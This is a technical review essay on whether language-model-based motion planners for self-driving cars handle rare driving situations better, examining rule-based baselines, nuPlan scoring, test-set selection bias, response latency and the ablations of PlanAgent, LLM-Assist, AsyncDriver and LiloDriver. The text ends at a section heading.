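# Do language-model planners handle rare driving situations better? The evidence and the validation it still needs

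## How planners drive a car, and what generalising to rare situations means

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) first record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, and prediction software estimates where those objects will go next. The planner then picks a trajectory, usually a series of points, each with a time, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking. These steps repeat several times a second.

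For decades engineers either wrote planners by hand or trained them on recordings of human driving. Since about 2023 research groups have also built planners around language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, often using multimodal versions that take images as well as text. These groups argue that hand-written rules and copied human driving both fail in rare situations, and that a model with general knowledge of the world will cope better. Judging that claim means comparing the new planners with the older ones, so readers need to know how the older ones work and how researchers score planners.

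In a chain of separate modules, mistakes in one module carry into the next. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that later stages amplify noise from perception, and that hand-made interfaces between modules limit the system's ability to adapt. If perception labels both a cardboard box and a concrete block "generic object", the planner cannot tell which one the car can safely drive over. End-to-end systems remove these interfaces. One network takes the camera images and outputs the trajectory or the steering, and training adjusts the whole network together. But according to the survey, such a network is opaque and sensitive to distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets later.

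### Rule-based planning

The simplest serious planner follows the middle of its lane and keeps a sensible distance from the car ahead. The rule for the distance comes from traffic physics. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, wanted to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways, and for that purpose they used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which gives a driver's acceleration at each moment:

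dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s∗/s)²]

s∗ = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the rate at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s∗ consists of a standstill distance s₀, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and a term that grows as the gap closes faster. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable rate of braking, and δ sets how the acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. The bracket starts at full acceleration, then subtracts one amount for the car's speed and another for its closeness to the car ahead.

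Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran IDM as a planner in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). The paper's supplementary material (2023) gives the settings as a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 1 m and δ = 4. With these settings, if a car is travelling at 8 m/s with a desired speed of 10 m/s, and is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 5 m/s, its desired gap is 1 + 12 + 24/(2√3), or 19.9 metres. This is almost equal to its actual gap, so its acceleration is 1 − 0.41 − 0.99 = −0.40 m/s², which is gentle braking. With a gap of 40 metres, the same car would speed up at 0.34 m/s², and with a gap of 10 metres it would brake at 3.4 m/s².

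IDM controls only speed, so the planner also needs a path. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes towards the goal, follows their centrelines, and treats a red light as a stationary obstacle.

Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed worked everywhere: depending on the value, the car drove aggressively or made too little progress. Their answer, PDM-Closed, tries several and keeps the best. It works like this:

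1. Search the map for a route and extract the centreline of its lanes.
2. Forecast all other road users for the next 8 seconds, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) along three lines (the centreline and one metre to either side of it).
4. Simulate each candidate for 4 seconds, including the small errors the controller makes when it tracks a path.
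5. Score each simulated run for collisions, leaving the road, wrong-way driving, progress, closeness to other cars and comfort.
6. Output the candidate with the highest score, or brake hard if even that one would hit something within 2 seconds.

PDM-Closed uses no learning, and its forecast in step 2 is very crude. Yet it became the standard baseline after the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, the benchmark behind much of this field's evidence. The winning entry was a hybrid planner that added a learned module to PDM-Closed, but the module changed only the points more than 2 seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller ignores, so the rules alone determined how the car drove.

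PDM-Closed cannot change lanes. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) add in *RAD-LAD* that it sets its possible paths at the start of a scenario and never revises them, so it gets stuck when its lane is blocked. Its scoring function also closely resembles nuPlan's.

### Imitation learning and why errors build up

A learned planner replaces the rules with data. In imitation learning, engineers record what human drivers encountered and did, then train a network to produce the same actions. If the network steers slightly too far left when it drives, the car moves off the line that human drivers keep, into a position that rarely appears in the recordings. Its next output is therefore likely to be worse, and the one after that worse again.

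Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a network errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own driving. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and every step after it may go wrong too. At ten decisions a second, a 15-second drive has 150 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 22.5 mistakes per drive, compared with 0.15 if the errors were independent.

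Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the trained network drive, has the expert label each situation it reaches with the right action, adds these examples to the training data and trains the network again. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could quickly recover from the network's errors. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions like this one, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it may query the expert. On a road the condition usually holds, since a driver who has drifted half a metre can steer back, but it fails when the first mistake is a crash.

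More data does not solve the problem either. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation to handle complex scenarios. They perturbed the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road, and penalised the network for them in training. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) describes two later remedies. One is to fine-tune a model on its own simulated drives. The other is to replace imitation of an expert with reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns by trial and error from a hand-written reward. Reinforcement learning has worked well on nuPlan, where rule-based planners still beat learned ones in 2023. *CaRL* (2025) reports closed-loop scores of 93.87 and 93.12 out of 100 in the benchmark's two traffic modes, which made it the first purely learned planner to beat the rule-based PDM-Closed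 in both.

But recovering from one's own drift and knowing what to do at an accident site are different skills. A planner can learn to correct its drift with enough practice on ordinary streets, but to handle an accident site it needs either examples of accident sites or knowledge from another source, such as a language model.

### Four uses of a language model

"Language-model planner" covers at least four designs, and they differ in how much the language model can affect what the wheels do.

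One way to plan with a language model is to have it write the waypoints as text. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-Driver does this: it puts the output of perception into a text prompt, has the model reason step by step, and takes the trajectory from the coordinates in the model's answer. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) objects that generating waypoints as text is inefficient and does nothing to enforce the geometry and physics of a moving car.

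Another approach is to let the model choose a behaviour, or a few parameters, and have a rule-based planner work out the trajectory. The model might output "change to the left lane" or a new target speed. Hallgarten and colleagues built a planner of this kind, and PlanAgent, by Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2024), has the model write the code of an IDM-based planner. The rule-based part guards against impossible trajectories, but it also limits what the model can do. If the rules include no way to go round an obstacle, an instruction to do so has no effect.

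The language model can also be used only in training. *Alpamayo-R1* cites two examples: VLM-AD, in which a vision-language model supervises the training of a driving network, and DiMA, which distils such a model's knowledge into a planner that contains no language model. This adds no computing time on the road, but the planner cannot reason in words about the scene and has only what the language model contributed to its weights during training. Ghosh and colleagues instead train one model on text and trajectories together, and at driving time it can write out its reasoning first or skip it.

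The fourth design is the driving VLA, or vision-language-action model, which turns camera images into a trajectory, often with written reasoning in between. In their survey, Hu and colleagues write the action as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (images, instructions, the car's own speed), F is a vision-language model and H is an "action head" that converts the model's internal state into movement. The head may output the action as text, compute numbers directly, select from a set of ready-made trajectories, or generate a new one by refining random noise. They also count "dual-system" models as VLAs. In these, a slow language model guides a fast conventional planner, which is similar to the behaviour-choosing design.

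A good result for one planner design is weak evidence that a different design will do well. A hybrid planner's success, for example, may come from its rules. If a model that learned from text does well with its reasoning switched off, the reasoning cannot be the cause.

### The case its proponents make

*Alpamayo-R1* describes end-to-end imitation as brittle in the situations that matter for safety, because the recordings contain few of them and the network learns little about cause and effect. On this view, language models supply what the recordings lack. They can also use extra computation in a hard situation by writing out intermediate steps before choosing an action. NVIDIA's researchers expect this to help the model weigh alternatives. They also value the text itself, because people can read it, other software can check it, and developers can reward it in training.

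An example from Hallgarten and colleagues shows the appeal of language-model planners. Two cars have collided and are touching in the lane. A planner that receives only bounding boxes and speeds treats them as stationary traffic, so it stops behind them and waits. A driver who knows what a crash is realises that the cars will not move off, and carefully drives round them.

Ghosh and colleagues make a narrower claim. They distinguish geometric from semantic difficulty, and argue that many scenarios labelled hard in benchmarks are only geometrically hard, because a rule-based planner that can change lanes handles them. Language should help with the rest, such as a crowded junction where nobody clearly has right of way. This claim is easier to test because it predicts where language should help and where it should not.

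Even proponents do not claim that general knowledge produces good driving by itself. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier driving VLAs for struggling outside their training distribution, and finds that much of the reasoning text in existing training sets is too vague to act on ("be cautious", "watch out") or based on superficial causes such as sunny weather. For general knowledge to improve driving in a rare situation, the model must have the relevant knowledge, recognise the scene, draw the right conclusion, and produce a trajectory that follows from that conclusion.

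### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

nuPlan comes from Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), who describe it in *Towards learning-based planning*. It holds 1,282 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, without heavy rain or night driving, which would have degraded the object labels. Researchers cut the recordings into 15-second scenarios. In the usual set-up a planner receives the labelled positions of objects instead of sensor data, which makes it a privileged planner: perception errors play no part in its result.

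In an open-loop test the car replays the human's drive whatever the planner outputs, and the score measures how far the planned path lies from the human's. In a closed-loop test the planner's output moves the car, so each decision changes what it faces next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in the open-source simulator CARLA, states the relation well: low error on recorded data is "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability". On nuPlan even "necessary" looks generous. These are Dauner and colleagues' results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, with 100 as the best possible score:

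| Planner | Kind | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| The human's recorded path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planners' ranking nearly reverses between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In one scenario, IDM lost most of its open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, although it drove in that lane without trouble. PDM-Open, a small network, predicted the human's lane correctly, but once it was in control, its errors accumulated and it left the road.

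Closed-loop tests differ in how the other road users behave. Non-reactive traffic replays its recorded motion regardless of what the tested car does, so a vehicle behind may drive straight into a planner that brakes earlier than the human did. Reactive traffic responds to the tested car. In nuPlan, the reactive cars run IDM, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording. Dauner and colleagues call non-reactive traffic excessively aggressive and reactive traffic unrealistically passive. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that IDM traffic may give IDM-based planners an unfair advantage, since the tested car and the traffic share the same assumptions. The human driver's own path scores only 80 in reactive traffic, presumably in part because the simulated cars are no longer where they were during the original drive.

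### How a nuPlan score is built

The closed-loop score of a scenario is a product of four conditions times a weighted average of four measures.

| Measure | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | multiplier | 0 after hitting a road user, ½ after hitting a static object such as a cone, otherwise 1 |
| Stays on drivable area | multiplier | 0 or 1 |
| Driving direction | multiplier | 0 after more than 6 m in oncoming traffic, ½ after more than 2 m, otherwise 1 |
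| Makes progress | multiplier | 0 below 20 per cent of the human's progress, otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 1 if it always exceeds 0.95 s, otherwise 0 |
| Progress | weight 5 | share of the human's progress, from 0 to 1 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | 0 to 1, by length and severity of the violation |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

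Suppose a planner pulls out round a parked van. It covers 80 per cent of the human's distance, keeps its time to collision above the threshold, slightly exceeds the speed limit (scoring 0.95) and swerves too sharply for comfort (scoring 0). The weighted average is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.95 + 2 × 0) / 16 = 0.80. The planner also drives 3 metres in the oncoming lane, which halves the score to 0.40. If it drove 7 metres there, the score would be zero.

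Now suppose a planner creeps up behind the same van and stops. If it has covered a quarter of the human's distance and done everything else perfectly, it scores (5 + 1.25 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.77. The formula can therefore score waiting above a manoeuvre that most human drivers would make, and it does so in the unusual scenes that matter here. For this reason, Hallgarten and colleagues switched off the driving-direction penalty in their own benchmark for overtaking and accident scenes, where the car has to enter the oncoming lane to get past.

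The benchmark's final score is the average over all scenarios, so it doesn't show how failures are distributed. A planner that scores 90 in every scenario has the same average as one that scores 100 in nine scenarios and 0 in a tenth, where it kills a pedestrian. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a revision of the benchmark with more lifelike reactive traffic, therefore also reports the share of scenarios with a score above zero and the share in which every core measure exceeds 0.5.

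### The long tail and three kinds of overfitting

The long tail is the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. If there were ten thousand such kinds and a car met each once in ten million kilometres, it would meet one of them every thousand kilometres on average. Because each kind is rare, it is hard to prepare for and recordings contain few examples of it. Nobody can ethically stage a child running into the road to supply the missing examples.

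A planner generalises when it does well in situations that neither its training data nor its designer's rules covered. Even mild novelty can lower performance. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained Urban Driver on Las Vegas alone, then tested it on ordinary streets with ordinary traffic in four cities. In reactive traffic, it scored 0.57 out of 1 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

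Overfitting means doing well on familiar material for reasons that do not carry over to new material. It takes three forms in this field, and a test that exposes one can miss the others.

A planner overfits to common driving when its training data consist almost entirely of lane-following and it learns little else. GameFormer, a learned planner, scores 75 on Val14 but 11 on interPlan, a set of rare scenarios that Hallgarten and colleagues constructed.

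A planner can overfit to a benchmark's scenario types without any training. PDM-Closed's score falls from 92 to 42 between the same two tests. Its designers chose its abilities and scoring function with nuPlan in mind, and nuPlan hardly ever requires a lane change. Planners can be overfitted to a benchmark of rare scenarios in the same way. Once its list of situations is public, engineers can write a rule for construction zones, or add a hint about them to a language model's prompt, and the score will rise without any improvement in situations that aren't on the list.

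The remaining form is reliance on shortcuts, cues that predict the right action in the recordings but not in general. A classic example is the car's own motion. Dauner and colleagues gave PDM-Open only the car's current state, with no information about the road or other vehicles, and it still scored 69 in open loop. Adding the car's motion over the previous two seconds raised that to 72 but cut its score in reactive closed-loop traffic from 51 to 38. In recordings, a car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so copying the trend scores well in open loop. In closed loop, the planner's own actions produced the trend, so copying it can repeat a mistake. PlanCNN, which does not receive the car's own state as an input, had the best closed-loop result among the learned planners in that comparison. A language model fine-tuned on such recordings can learn the same shortcut, and its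 written explanation may read well even when the path only continues what the car was already doing.

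## Tests on replayed traffic: PlanAgent and nuPlan

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues made an early, clear version of the claim that a language model helps where rules and imitation fail, when they tested PlanAgent on nuPlan's replayed recordings. PlanAgent is now outdated. Its language model, GPT-4V, is several generations old, and planners without any language model have passed its scores. But its design is easy to follow, and the paper reports enough ablations (runs with one component removed or swapped) to show roughly where the gain came from. Others have also reused the paper's test set and argument.

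### How PlanAgent works

PlanAgent is a hybrid planner. GPT-4V picks the settings and a rule-based planner drives. Every two seconds of simulated time, the system goes through these steps:

1. Draw a bird's-eye map with lanes, centrelines, crossings, static obstacles, vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in different colours. Red arrows show which way each road user is moving, and longer arrows mean higher speeds.
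2. Describe the nearby traffic in text. The software cuts the lane centrelines into pieces of equal length, finds the piece the car is on and the eight around it, and lists only the road users and obstacles there.
3. Ask GPT-4V about the scene: what type it is, what the traffic light shows, what calls for caution, and whether another vehicle is in the same lane.
4. Ask for one instruction about speed (accelerate, slow down or hold) and one about lanes (move left, move right or stay), with reasons.
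5. Have GPT-4V write code that calls an IDM planner with five settings: the centreline to follow, the vehicle to treat as the leader, a speed limit, a maximum acceleration and a maximum deceleration.
6. Simulate the result briefly, using PDM-Closed's method, and score it. If the score is at least 0.75, drive. Otherwise go back to step 3, for at most three tries in total. If all three fail, use the last one anyway.

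For one example scene, the text in step 2 contains this information:

| Road user | Position | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car itself | – | – | 4.00 m/s, accelerating at 0.98 m/s² |
| Vehicle 004 | ahead, same lane | 11.61 m | not given |
| Vehicle 003 | behind to the right, next lane | 10.53 m | 1.98 m/s |

The prompt describes this in sentences. For example, vehicle 004 is "driving on the front node of yours, in the same lane". These descriptions average 141 tokens (word fragments), about a third as many as two earlier language-model planners needed.

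In one test scene, GPT-4V identified a roundabout with merging traffic, inferred that the vehicle ahead was waiting for others to merge, and chose the left lane. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, got stuck in the middle of the road.

### The scores

Zheng and colleagues used two sets of nuPlan scenarios, Val14 and Test14-hard. Val14 contains mostly ordinary driving, and PDM-Closed became known for its results on it. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Test14-hard as a test of long-tail driving and also presented PlanTF, a learned planner.

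| Planner | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.51 | 91.79 | 65.07 | 75.18 |
| PlanTF | 84.83 | 76.78 | 72.68 | 61.70 |
| PlanAgent | 93.26 | 92.75 | 72.51 | 76.82 |

PDM-Closed drops sharply on the hard set in non-reactive traffic, and PlanTF is weak on the ordinary set. PlanAgent comes first in three columns and a close second in the fourth. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the language model's reasoning and ability to generalise carried over to driving.

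Most of the leads over PDM-Closed are small, though. Val14 has 1,118 scenarios, so turning one complete failure into a perfect drive adds 0.09 points to the average, and leads of 0.75 and 0.96 points amount to about eight and eleven such scenarios. Test14-hard has about 280 scenarios, so the same change adds 0.36 points. PlanAgent's 1.64-point lead there in reactive traffic amounts to fewer than five scenarios. Only its 7.44-point lead in non-reactive traffic, equivalent to about 21, is large. GPT-4V can give different answers to the same prompt, and Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the smaller leads could be luck.

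Their Val14 results also contain an error: seven of the baseline rows are identical to the figures that Cheng and colleagues reported for a different test set, Test14-random. IDM, for example, is listed at 70.39 in non-reactive traffic, but its Val14 score is about 76. The PDM-Closed and PlanTF rows are not affected, so the main comparison still holds, but the error makes the older planners look worse than they were.

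### Where the gain comes from

The ablations, all on Test14-hard, tell more than the headline scores:

| Version | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, for comparison | 65.07 | 75.18 |
| PlanAgent, complete | 72.51 | 76.82 |
| Without the simulate-and-score check | 69.84 | 74.08 |
| Without the questions about the scene | 70.09 | 75.26 |
| Without the speed and lane instructions | 70.60 | 75.39 |
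| Without the map picture and the lane-graph text | 67.96 | 72.44 |
| LLaVA-13B instead of GPT-4V | 69.40 | 73.89 |
| CogVLM instead of GPT-4V | 68.37 | 72.21 |
| LLaVA-7B instead of GPT-4V | 67.73 | 72.06 |

In reactive traffic, PlanAgent with GPT-4V scores slightly below the rule-based PDM-Closed when the check, which uses PDM-Closed's own simulation method, is removed. Even with the check, PlanAgent scored below PDM-Closed when it used any of the three open models instead. Removing the scene questions leaves PlanAgent 0.08 points ahead of PDM-Closed.

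In non-reactive traffic, every version of PlanAgent beats PDM-Closed, including those with a much weaker model or with both scene inputs removed, so the cause is more likely to be something all the versions share. One possibility is that they can follow a neighbouring lane's centreline, which PDM-Closed cannot do. The results by scenario type are consistent with this, as PlanAgent did better in lane changes, turns, pick-up and drop-off zones, and scenes with high sideways acceleration.

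The evidence lacks a test that keeps the IDM code and the check but picks the settings at random or by a simple rule, with neighbouring lanes among the options. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 7.44 points came from GPT-4V's knowledge and how much from permission to change lanes.

The best evidence for the language model comes from comparing models. With everything else fixed, the non-reactive score rises from 67.73 with LLaVA-7B to 72.51 with GPT-4V, so the quality of the model matters. This could be because GPT-4V made good decisions that no simple rule would make, or just because the smaller models made more mistakes with the settings. The missing experiment would also distinguish between these explanations.

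Zheng and colleagues also varied how often the system calls GPT-4V. Calls every one, two and three seconds gave scores of 76.10, 76.82 and 75.26 in reactive traffic. That 1.56-point spread is almost as large as PlanAgent's lead over PDM-Closed, and the headline result uses the interval that scored best on the test set.

### How Cheng and colleagues chose the hard scenarios

Test14-hard covers the 14 scenario types of the 2023 nuPlan challenge. For each type, Cheng and colleagues ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios and kept the 20 on which it scored lowest. "Hard" therefore means hard for PDM-Closed, the planner that PlanAgent and PlanTF were meant to beat.

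Suppose two planners, A and B, each drive 1,000 scenarios, with 100 points for a success and 0 for a failure. A fails in 100 of them and B fails in a different 100, so they are equally good and both average 90. If someone then builds a test set from A's failures, A scores 0 on it and B scores 100, and B appears to have solved the problem of rare situations.

Keeping the worst 20 of every 100 scenarios reduces the effect but does not remove it. If A fails in 10 of every 100, the hard set holds those 10 plus 10 that A handled, so A scores 50. B fails in about one of the 20 and scores about 94. Even if B failed twice as often as A overall, it would still score about 89 on this set, well above A, as long as its failures were in different scenarios from A's.

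How far this distorts a real comparison depends on how much the planners' failures overlap. Cheng and colleagues also tested on Test14-random, which holds 20 randomly chosen scenarios of each type, so the falls from one set to the other give some idea:

| Planner | Non-reactive, random → hard | Fall | Reactive, random → hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human's recorded path | 94.0 → 86.0 | 8.1 | 75.9 → 68.8 | 7.1 |
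| IDM | 70.4 → 56.2 | 14.2 | 72.4 → 62.3 | 10.2 |
| PlanTF | 86.5 → 72.7 | 13.8 | 80.6 → 61.7 | 18.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 90.1 → 65.1 | 25.0 | 91.6 → 75.2 | 16.5 |

Every planner scores lower on the hard set, and so does the human driver's own path, so the set measures some real difficulty. In non-reactive traffic, PDM-Closed's score falls the most of all the planners Cheng and colleagues tested, about 11 points more than IDM's or PlanTF's. They took this as a sign that rules generalise badly and that PlanTF generalises better, but selecting the scenarios this way would produce a gap of this kind by itself. In reactive traffic, PlanTF's score falls more than PDM-Closed's. They don't report which traffic mode they used for the selection. If it was non-reactive, that would help to explain why PlanAgent's lead is so much larger in that mode.

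A result from November 2026 is close to the example of A and B. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tests textbook methods that use no learning. One, a lattice planner, generates smooth candidate paths with different sideways shifts and end speeds, discards those that would collide, and picks the one with the lowest penalty from the rest. It scores 90.0 and 90.4 on Val14 in the two traffic modes, below PDM-Closed's 92.8 and 92.1. On Test14-hard it scores 75.3 and 79.3, well above PDM-Closed and also above PlanAgent. A simpler method, which considers only the speeds and turning rates the car can reach within half a second, scores 76.8 on Test14-hard in reactive traffic, the same as PlanAgent. A planner therefore doesn't need general knowledge of the world to match PlanAgent on Test14-hard.

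This doesn't make PDM-Closed a good planner for difficult traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on 1,000 hard scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, chosen without using any planner's failures. The scenarios were ranked by features such as how many paths crossed the human driver's, how often a collision was less than three seconds away and how many road users were nearby. Under the paper's own scoring formula and with IDM traffic, its version of PDM-Closed scores 24 on these scenarios and 64 on randomly chosen ones. The ranking halves the weight of any scenario that needs no turn or lane change. This puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because it cannot change lanes, but the same criterion applies to every planner. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, with no language model, scores 45 on the hard scenarios, and combining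 it with PDM-Closed gives 57.

### A simulator that waits

A call to GPT-4V took 5.57 seconds on average, and PlanAgent made one every two seconds of simulated time. The simulation must therefore have paused during each call, although the paper does not discuss this. Fifteen seconds of driving would have needed about 40 seconds of computing, or about two minutes if every decision took three tries. On a road, a car at 10 m/s would travel 56 metres during one call, so the answer would apply to a scene the car had left. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the delay makes deployment difficult and expect better models to solve the problem.

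The scores therefore show how GPT-4V would perform if it answered instantly. The comparison of calling intervals does not test the effect of response delay, because it varies how often new answers arrive but not how outdated they are when they arrive.

Some simulators slow the clock instead of stopping it. *Patronus* (2026) describes a CARLA set-up in which a driving VLA took a median of 10.9 seconds per answer on a desktop computer. The simulation ran at about half real-time speed, so the delay was only about 5 seconds in simulated time.

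*SWIFT* (2026) measures how delayed commands affect driving in the CARLA simulator. The simulation kept running while each command from the driving model arrived late, and the car held its previous throttle, brake and steering in the meantime. On the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, the driving score was 75.6 out of 100 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 with half a second and 11.3 with a full second. With a one-second delay, the car successfully completed under 1 per cent of the routes. Delay would probably affect PlanAgent less, because its IDM planner could keep braking for the car ahead while it waited for new settings. But a test that pauses the simulation until the planner responds can't measure how much PlanAgent's performance would drop.

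A fairly simple remedy, which *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) proposes, is to time each run of the model and move the simulated world forward by that amount before the model's answer takes effect. Newer models still need this correction. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four current general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla that kept moving while they computed, and their median times to produce a new driving command ranged from 4.9 to 22.2 seconds.

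### LLM-Assist, AsyncDriver and LiloDriver

Three other planners from the same period use the language model in different parts of the system, and their ablations raise the same doubts about the source of the gains.

*LLM-Assist* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) let PDM-Closed drive and called GPT-3 only when PDM-Closed's best candidate path scored below a threshold. In one version GPT-3 wrote the path itself, and the combined planner scored 90.11 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic and 90.32 in reactive traffic, worse than PDM-Closed alone (92.51 and 91.79). In the other version GPT-3 adjusted PDM-Closed's parameters, such as its sideways offset and its gap to the car ahead, and the combined planner scored 93.05 and 92.20, better than PDM-Closed alone. The share of scenarios without an at-fault collision rose from 98.05 to 98.31 per cent in non-reactive traffic, a difference of about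 three scenarios. When GPT-3 drove alone on a sample of 140 scenarios, it scored 18 and 22.

These gains of about half a point are hard to tell from noise. Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, moved the reactive score between 91.91 and 92.24, a range nearly as wide as the gain of 0.41. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 at setting the parameters (91.11 against 92.16, with one call per step), which is odd if the gains come from general knowledge. The number of calls mattered more in non-reactive traffic, where one call per step gained 0.01 points and four gained 0.54. The system scores every suggestion and keeps the best, so some of the benefit may come just from having more candidates.

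Sharan and colleagues partly answer this. When they gave PDM-Closed 8,505 combinations of parameters instead of 15, its score fell to 77.78. They suspect the cause is the crude forecast that PDM-Closed uses to score its candidates. With thousands of options, some will look safe only because the forecast is wrong. A few sensible suggestions from GPT-3 therefore work better than a blind search, but the paper does not compare them with similar suggestions from an engineer.

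*Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving*, by Chen, Ding and colleagues, presents AsyncDriver, which feeds the internal state of a language model into a learned planner based on GameFormer. The language model, the open Llama2-13B, takes the scene and the route instructions as input and produces no text while driving. The two parts run at different rates, so the planner does not have to wait for new output from the language model at every step. The test set, Hard20, has the same bias as Test14-hard because Chen and colleagues kept the 20 scenarios of each type on which PDM-Closed scored lowest, 279 in all.

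In reactive traffic, AsyncDriver scores 65.00, PDM-Closed 64.18 and GameFormer 62.05. With PDM-Closed's scorer selecting the path, AsyncDriver reaches 67.48. PDM-Closed avoids at-fault collisions in more scenarios (87.8 per cent) than AsyncDriver does with the scorer (87.6 per cent) or without it (85.1 per cent). AsyncDriver's higher overall scores come from other parts of the score, such as comfort.

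Chen and colleagues ran a control that PlanAgent lacks, replacing the language model with an ordinary network trained from scratch. The score fell from 65.00 to 63.59, so pretrained knowledge added 1.4 points, or about four scenarios, in this single comparison. When they ran the language model only once per 15-second scenario, the system still beat GameFormer by more than a point, so at least part of the benefit does not depend on the model receiving updates as the scenario unfolds. Chen and colleagues concede that their work "falls short of substantiating their generalization properties for the planning task".

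LiloDriver, by Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), adds a memory. The system groups similar scenes, tests many parameter settings for PDM-style planners on each group in simulation, and stores the best. While driving, a language model picks from these stored planners once every 15 seconds, which on nuPlan means once per scenario. LiloDriver initially scores 69.92 on Test14-hard in non-reactive traffic. After adding settings for four difficult scenario types to its memory, it scores 73.10, slightly more than PlanAgent.

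But the system encountered those four types in Test14-hard itself. The rise shows that it can adapt to a known kind of scene without retraining, but not how it would handle situations it has never encountered. The score is 69.19 without the language model and 69.04 without the memory. The language model seems to help by matching scenes to stored settings, but *LiloDriver* does not report whether a simple search for the most similar stored scene would do this equally well.

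### Later scores and missing images

By late 2026 the highest scores on these sets belong to planners without a language model. Look lists several, including PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, learned planners that leave the final selection or refinement of the path to hand-written rules:

| Planner | Language model | Val14, non-reactive / reactive | Test14-hard, non-reactive / reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
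| PDM-Closed | no | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| Lattice planner | no | 90.0 / 90.4 | 75.3 / 79.3 |
| PLUTO | no | 92.9 / 89.7 | 80.1 / 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | no | 94.3 / 92.9 | 78.9 / 82.0 |
| LLM-Assist | yes | 93.1 / 92.2 | – |
| PlanAgent | yes | 93.3 / 92.8 | 72.5 / 76.8 |
| LiloDriver, after adapting | yes | – | 73.1 / – |

Diffusion Planner with refinement beats PlanAgent in all four tests. The rule-based planner RAD, by Ghosh and colleagues, scores 80.5 on Test14-hard in reactive traffic. AsyncDriver still serves as a baseline, for instance in *Large Language Model Enhanced Differentiable Trajectory Planning for IoT-Enabled Autonomous Driving* (2026). PlanAgent has had less attention. Ghosh and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had proposed a closed-loop language-based planner for nuPlan, although PlanAgent is one. These comparisons are between old language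 models and newer conventional planners, so they cannot show what a current language model would add.

Even a current model would gain little from general knowledge on Val14. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that following the lane and checking for collisions is nearly enough to solve it. The simulated traffic is also easy to handle. When *nuPlan-R* replaced the IDM-driven cars with more lifelike traffic, rule-based planners and a hybrid planner scored lower, and the planners' ranking on Test14-hard changed on some measures.

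nuPlan also withholds most of what a multimodal model could use. As *VLMPlanner* (2025) notes, its closed-loop test supplies camera images only for the first frame, which forced that paper's researchers to adopt a different test procedure for their image-based planner. PlanAgent's "image" is a drawing made from object labels. In it, the crashed cars of Hallgarten and colleagues' example would look like any other stopped vehicles.

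## Tests on constructed rare scenarios: interPlan and RAD-LAD

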